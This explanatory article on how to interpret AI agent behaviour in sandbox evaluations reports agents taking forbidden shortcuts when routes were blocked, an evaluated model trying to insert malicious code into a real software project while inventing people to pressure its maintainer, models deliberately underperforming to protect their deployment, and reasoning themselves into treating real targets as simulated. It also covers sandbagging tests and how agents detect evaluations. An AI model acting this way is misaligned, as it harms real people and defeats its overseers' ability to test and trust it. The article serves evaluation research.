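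Blocking the official route raised the rate from about 2 to 18 per cent. The block may have increased a, the models' willingness to break the rule. It may also have increased n, the chance of noticing the shortcut, because a model that finishes the task the official way has little reason to look further. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues judged that 83 of the 86 cases were real attempts to complete the task through the shortcut. In 74 of these the model had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had seen the rule before acting, because it had opened the relevant policy or another document that stated the limit.

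When the official route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported that the budget was still short and left the task unfinished. Both models could have taken the credits, so the sandbox doesn't explain why only GLM-5.1 did.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut in 168 runs each, so the average rate for each model across all the versions could be as high as about 1.8 per cent. But each model did the version with the blocked route only 21 times, so its rate there could be as high as 13 per cent. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn against treating their results as estimates of risk in real use. The tasks were short and involved no live users, and getting round a blocked route took some skill.

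### Nineteen actions on the open internet

The models in that study acted only on files and services inside the sandbox, but in July 2026 agents in an AISI evaluation acted on real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the institute was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them, in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access to download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capability.

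In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's intended scope. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took no such action, but they had only 44 runs in total, or about nine each. Nine runs without such an action rule out only rates above roughly 28 per cent.

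The runs weren't independent either. Each began with a fresh copy of a model, but later agents could find what earlier ones had left on the internet. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one connected line of activity, so neither 19 in 122 nor 10 in 122 is a reliable estimate of how often an agent would start such activity on its own.

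The barrier around AISI's own systems held, and the agents didn't try to break it. AISI had opened the internet access itself. It had not specifically told the agents not to use the internet in this way, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how these models respond to an explicit prohibition, but better evidence of what they do when they have to infer a task's limits themselves.

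In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent within the intended scope. This resembles the blocked official route, and AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards this kind of behaviour. But in other runs, agents went outside the scope even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports a follow-up in which Anthropic restarted models from one point in the record of the attack. Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83 per cent of these replays, while three other models attacked in 0 to 13 per cent. The replays hold the first two factors nearly fixed, because the attack is possible and the record has led up to it, so the 83 per cent is closer to a propensity than the 21 per cent is. But the record came from a run that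 ended in an attack, and its reasoning may already have favoured attacking, so the 83 per cent doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 would attack after noticing that it could.

### Could not, misunderstood or would not

An agent that doesn't do something may be unable to do it, may have misunderstood what people want, or may be unwilling. The interventions that distinguish these explanations in people also work on software, and the observer can try each one on a fresh copy of the agent. For example, if the agent opens a finance folder it had left unopened once its instructions permit it, then it was able to open the folder before. If it still doesn't open the folder, it may be unable to, or may have no use for the figures inside.

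An agent might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call *sandbagging* (the term is unrelated to sandboxes). *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test for it. The paper imagines an agent that likes doing dangerous things and gives it 50 tasks, each scored from 0 (safe) to 90 (extremely dangerous). If the agent's total reaches a threshold, the testers shut it down. Otherwise, they release it to act as it likes for some number of further steps. The agent has five possible actions, of which its favourite scores 78.4 on average and the safest 2.4.

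The test compares two explanations of the scores r₁, r₂ and so on:

- The agent is sandbagging. It knows the threshold and picks the action with the best long-run prospects at each step, which gives the scores a probability f₀.
- The agent is incompetent. It takes the safest action every time because it can do no better, which gives the scores a probability f₁.

The observer calculates f₁/f₀ and concludes that the agent is incompetent if the ratio is high enough. For a given risk of wrongly clearing a sandbagger, no other test correctly clears more of the incompetent agents.

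For example, a score of 90 follows the favourite action 75 per cent of the time and the safest action only 1 per cent of the time. If a sandbagger would have used its favourite action at that step, a single 90 multiplies the odds of sandbagging over incompetence by 75.

With a lenient threshold, a sandbagger does best by collecting some high scores early and becoming cautious as its total approaches the limit, and those early scores reveal it. In simulations, the test was almost perfect with a threshold of 500, but almost useless with a threshold of 100 when the agent expected only 100 free steps after its release. Such an agent has to play safe from the beginning, so its scores look like those of an incompetent agent. If sandbagging and incompetence predict the same scores, no amount of data can distinguish them, as with the short route that nobody took.

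The test relies on strong assumptions. The observer must know how likely each action is to produce each score, and incompetence must take the one form the observer assumes. The agent must know how the evaluation works, calculate the best strategy exactly and not expect anyone to apply this test. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated agent might sandbag in a way that avoids detection. They tested only simulated agents, so their results don't show how well the method would work on a real model. As a precaution, they suggest keeping agents from learning how strict the threshold is or how much freedom they will have afterwards.

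Misunderstanding can look like sandbagging too. Kroiz and Singh gave models an arithmetic test along with a document stating that any model scoring above 50 per cent would lose its arithmetic skills and not be deployed. DeepSeek R1 scored 50 per cent or less in 60.5 per cent of runs, although it could answer nearly every question correctly. In its written reasoning, R1 often quoted a sentence in the prompt about wanting to find out whether it could be deployed, and it seems to have concluded that the testers wanted a low score. When Kroiz and Singh removed that sentence and made the consequences look less like an instruction, without telling the model to do its best, the share of low-scoring runs fell to 4.2 per cent for R1 and from 31.6 per cent to zero for OpenAI's o3.

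They took this as evidence that both models had been confused. But the changes also made the consequences less prominent, so the models may have given them less weight. The conclusion is weaker for o3, because other researchers found that it also underperformed under prompts without the confusing sentence. It did so when a high score threatened its deployment or its skills, but not when the score had other kinds of consequences. Finding one rewording that removes bad behaviour does not show that confusion explains all of it.

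AISI encountered a similar problem in a fully simulated test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security reports that the model completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The model often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, so it may have misunderstood what was allowed. AISI then changed the instructions to limit the test explicitly to a list of local systems. The model still occasionally completed an attack, and confusion about the scope is a less convincing explanation for those runs.

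An agent may also understand its situation and fail to act on what it knows. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave an agent tasks that nobody could complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks, but it stopped, gave the right reason and didn't make up a result in only 26 of those. An observer therefore can't infer that an agent thinks a task is possible from the fact that it carries on.

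Chen and colleagues then changed the agent's prompts and the software controlling it, but not the model itself. On the tasks they used to choose the changes, the share that met the full standard rose from 45.3 to 93.8 per cent. In a separate version of the experiment, with customer-service tasks, the changed agent handled impossible requests in new tasks no better than the original, and its success on possible ones fell from 59.4 to 28.1 per cent. An agent's propensities therefore depend on both the model and the software around it. An agent that gives up on everything would pass any test that counts only forbidden acts, so the observer should also record whether the agent completes its tasks.

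### When the agent suspects a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks nothing it does will have real consequences. The observer therefore can't assume that suspicion always makes sandbox results too favourable.

Suppose the agent notices the finance folder in all 300 runs but never opens it when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 36 per cent of runs, the other 192 still place an upper limit of about 1.5 per cent on how often it would open the folder when it does not suspect a test. If it is suspicious in 95 per cent of runs, only 15 are relevant and the limit rises to 18 per cent.

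Suspicion is difficult to measure because a model might suspect a test without mentioning it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. They counted how often two of the models spontaneously mentioned that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 per cent of cases when it reasoned before answering and 26.5 per cent when it didn't. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1 and 12.7 per cent. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 clear mentions in 1,680 runs, and caution that they can't tell how many suspicions went unexpressed.

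Souly and colleagues also asked models which of two records came from a test. When both records showed ordinary programming work, the best model was right 62 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily, which suggests that the subject matter revealed the test more than any flaw in the simulation did. This problem may be unavoidable, because few models do such sensitive work outside tests. But if real work of this kind would make a model equally suspicious, its behaviour in the test may still be representative.

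Removing every clue from the sandbox isn't a complete solution because, as AISI points out, an empty environment can itself suggest a test. The observer also shouldn't simply discard the runs in which the agent mentions a test, because the remaining runs would include both those in which it suspected nothing and those in which it didn't voice its suspicion.

Changing the evidence the agent has is more informative. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions up to the attack on the software project. AISI then repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the evaluation. The model attacked as often as before. When asked, it often agreed that attacking would be harmful, but attacked anyway. In its reasoning, it frequently concluded, wrongly,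 that the target was simulated.

If Mythos 5 had attacked because it sincerely believed the target was simulated, convincing evidence that he was real should have reduced the attacks. AISI concluded that the model was engaging in *motivated reasoning*, choosing beliefs that let it continue. The model may instead have taken the edits for part of the simulation, in which case they never changed its belief. Under either explanation, what it wrote about the target poorly predicted what it would do.

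Better behaviour is just as hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these tests, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement.

### How far to rely on sandbox results

A sandbox gives an observer more control than almost any study of people. The observer can choose which alternatives to offer, check that they work, replay the same moment with one fact changed, and learn about harmful acts without waiting for someone to suffer from them. A single forbidden act proves that the act was possible and that the agent found it and was willing to do it, at least in those circumstances. The comparisons in *Instrumental Choices* would be very difficult to make with records of ordinary use, where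 nobody knows which shortcuts the agents noticed.

Most of the objections concern clean records, since the alternative may have been missing or hidden, or the agent may have suspected a test. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often openly refused to help with the research. They warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident that it won't be caught, or when something they didn't test for triggers it. Such a model could pass any number of tests that it recognised. A defender can reply that employers learn something from a trial period even though a person could hide misconduct in the same way. But an employee's trial usually takes place in the real workplace, and a person can't work in ten thousand places at once. A record of 300 clean runs can establish only that an agent's rate of forbidden acts is no higher than about 1 per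 cent, and at that rate it would commit 100 of them in 10,000 runs.

Sandbox results are much better at showing that an agent will do something than that it won't. They can justify adding a safeguard and show which conditions make bad behaviour more common. A clean record is a poor reason to remove a barrier, especially if the barrier may have produced the record. AISI similarly concluded from its incident that containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within its limits. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs tests.

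### A checklist for reporting

Someone who reports how an agent behaved in a sandbox should state:

- which model and surrounding software they tested, and which safeguards they switched off;
- whether they removed, hid, simulated or forbade each alternative they are making a claim about, and the exact wording of any rule;
- what the designers expected to be possible, who checked it from inside the sandbox, and any errors that came to light later;
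- whether the permitted route worked, and whether the alternative would have helped the agent;
- the number of runs for each model and version, and whether anything carried over between runs;
- in how many runs the agent noticed the alternative, tried it and succeeded, with a confidence limit for any count of zero;
- whether the agent could do the act when permitted, and whether it completed its ordinary work;
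- how they looked for suspicion of a test, how often they found it, and how the agent behaved with and without it.

A report on an agent that did something it shouldn't have needs further details. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which highly capable agents significantly exceed the limits set by their task or by human oversight without anyone directing them to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that reports of incidents and near misses should follow a common format, covering the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained the incident and what effects the incident had.

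For the finance folder, a useful report might read: "A tester confirmed that the agent's account could read the folder. We told the agent not to open it. The agent listed the folder's name in 240 of 300 runs and opened it in none, so we estimate that it would open the folder in no more than 1.2 per cent of runs under these conditions. In 30 runs, it mentioned that it might be in a test. When we allowed it to use the folder, it did so in 19 of 20 runs."
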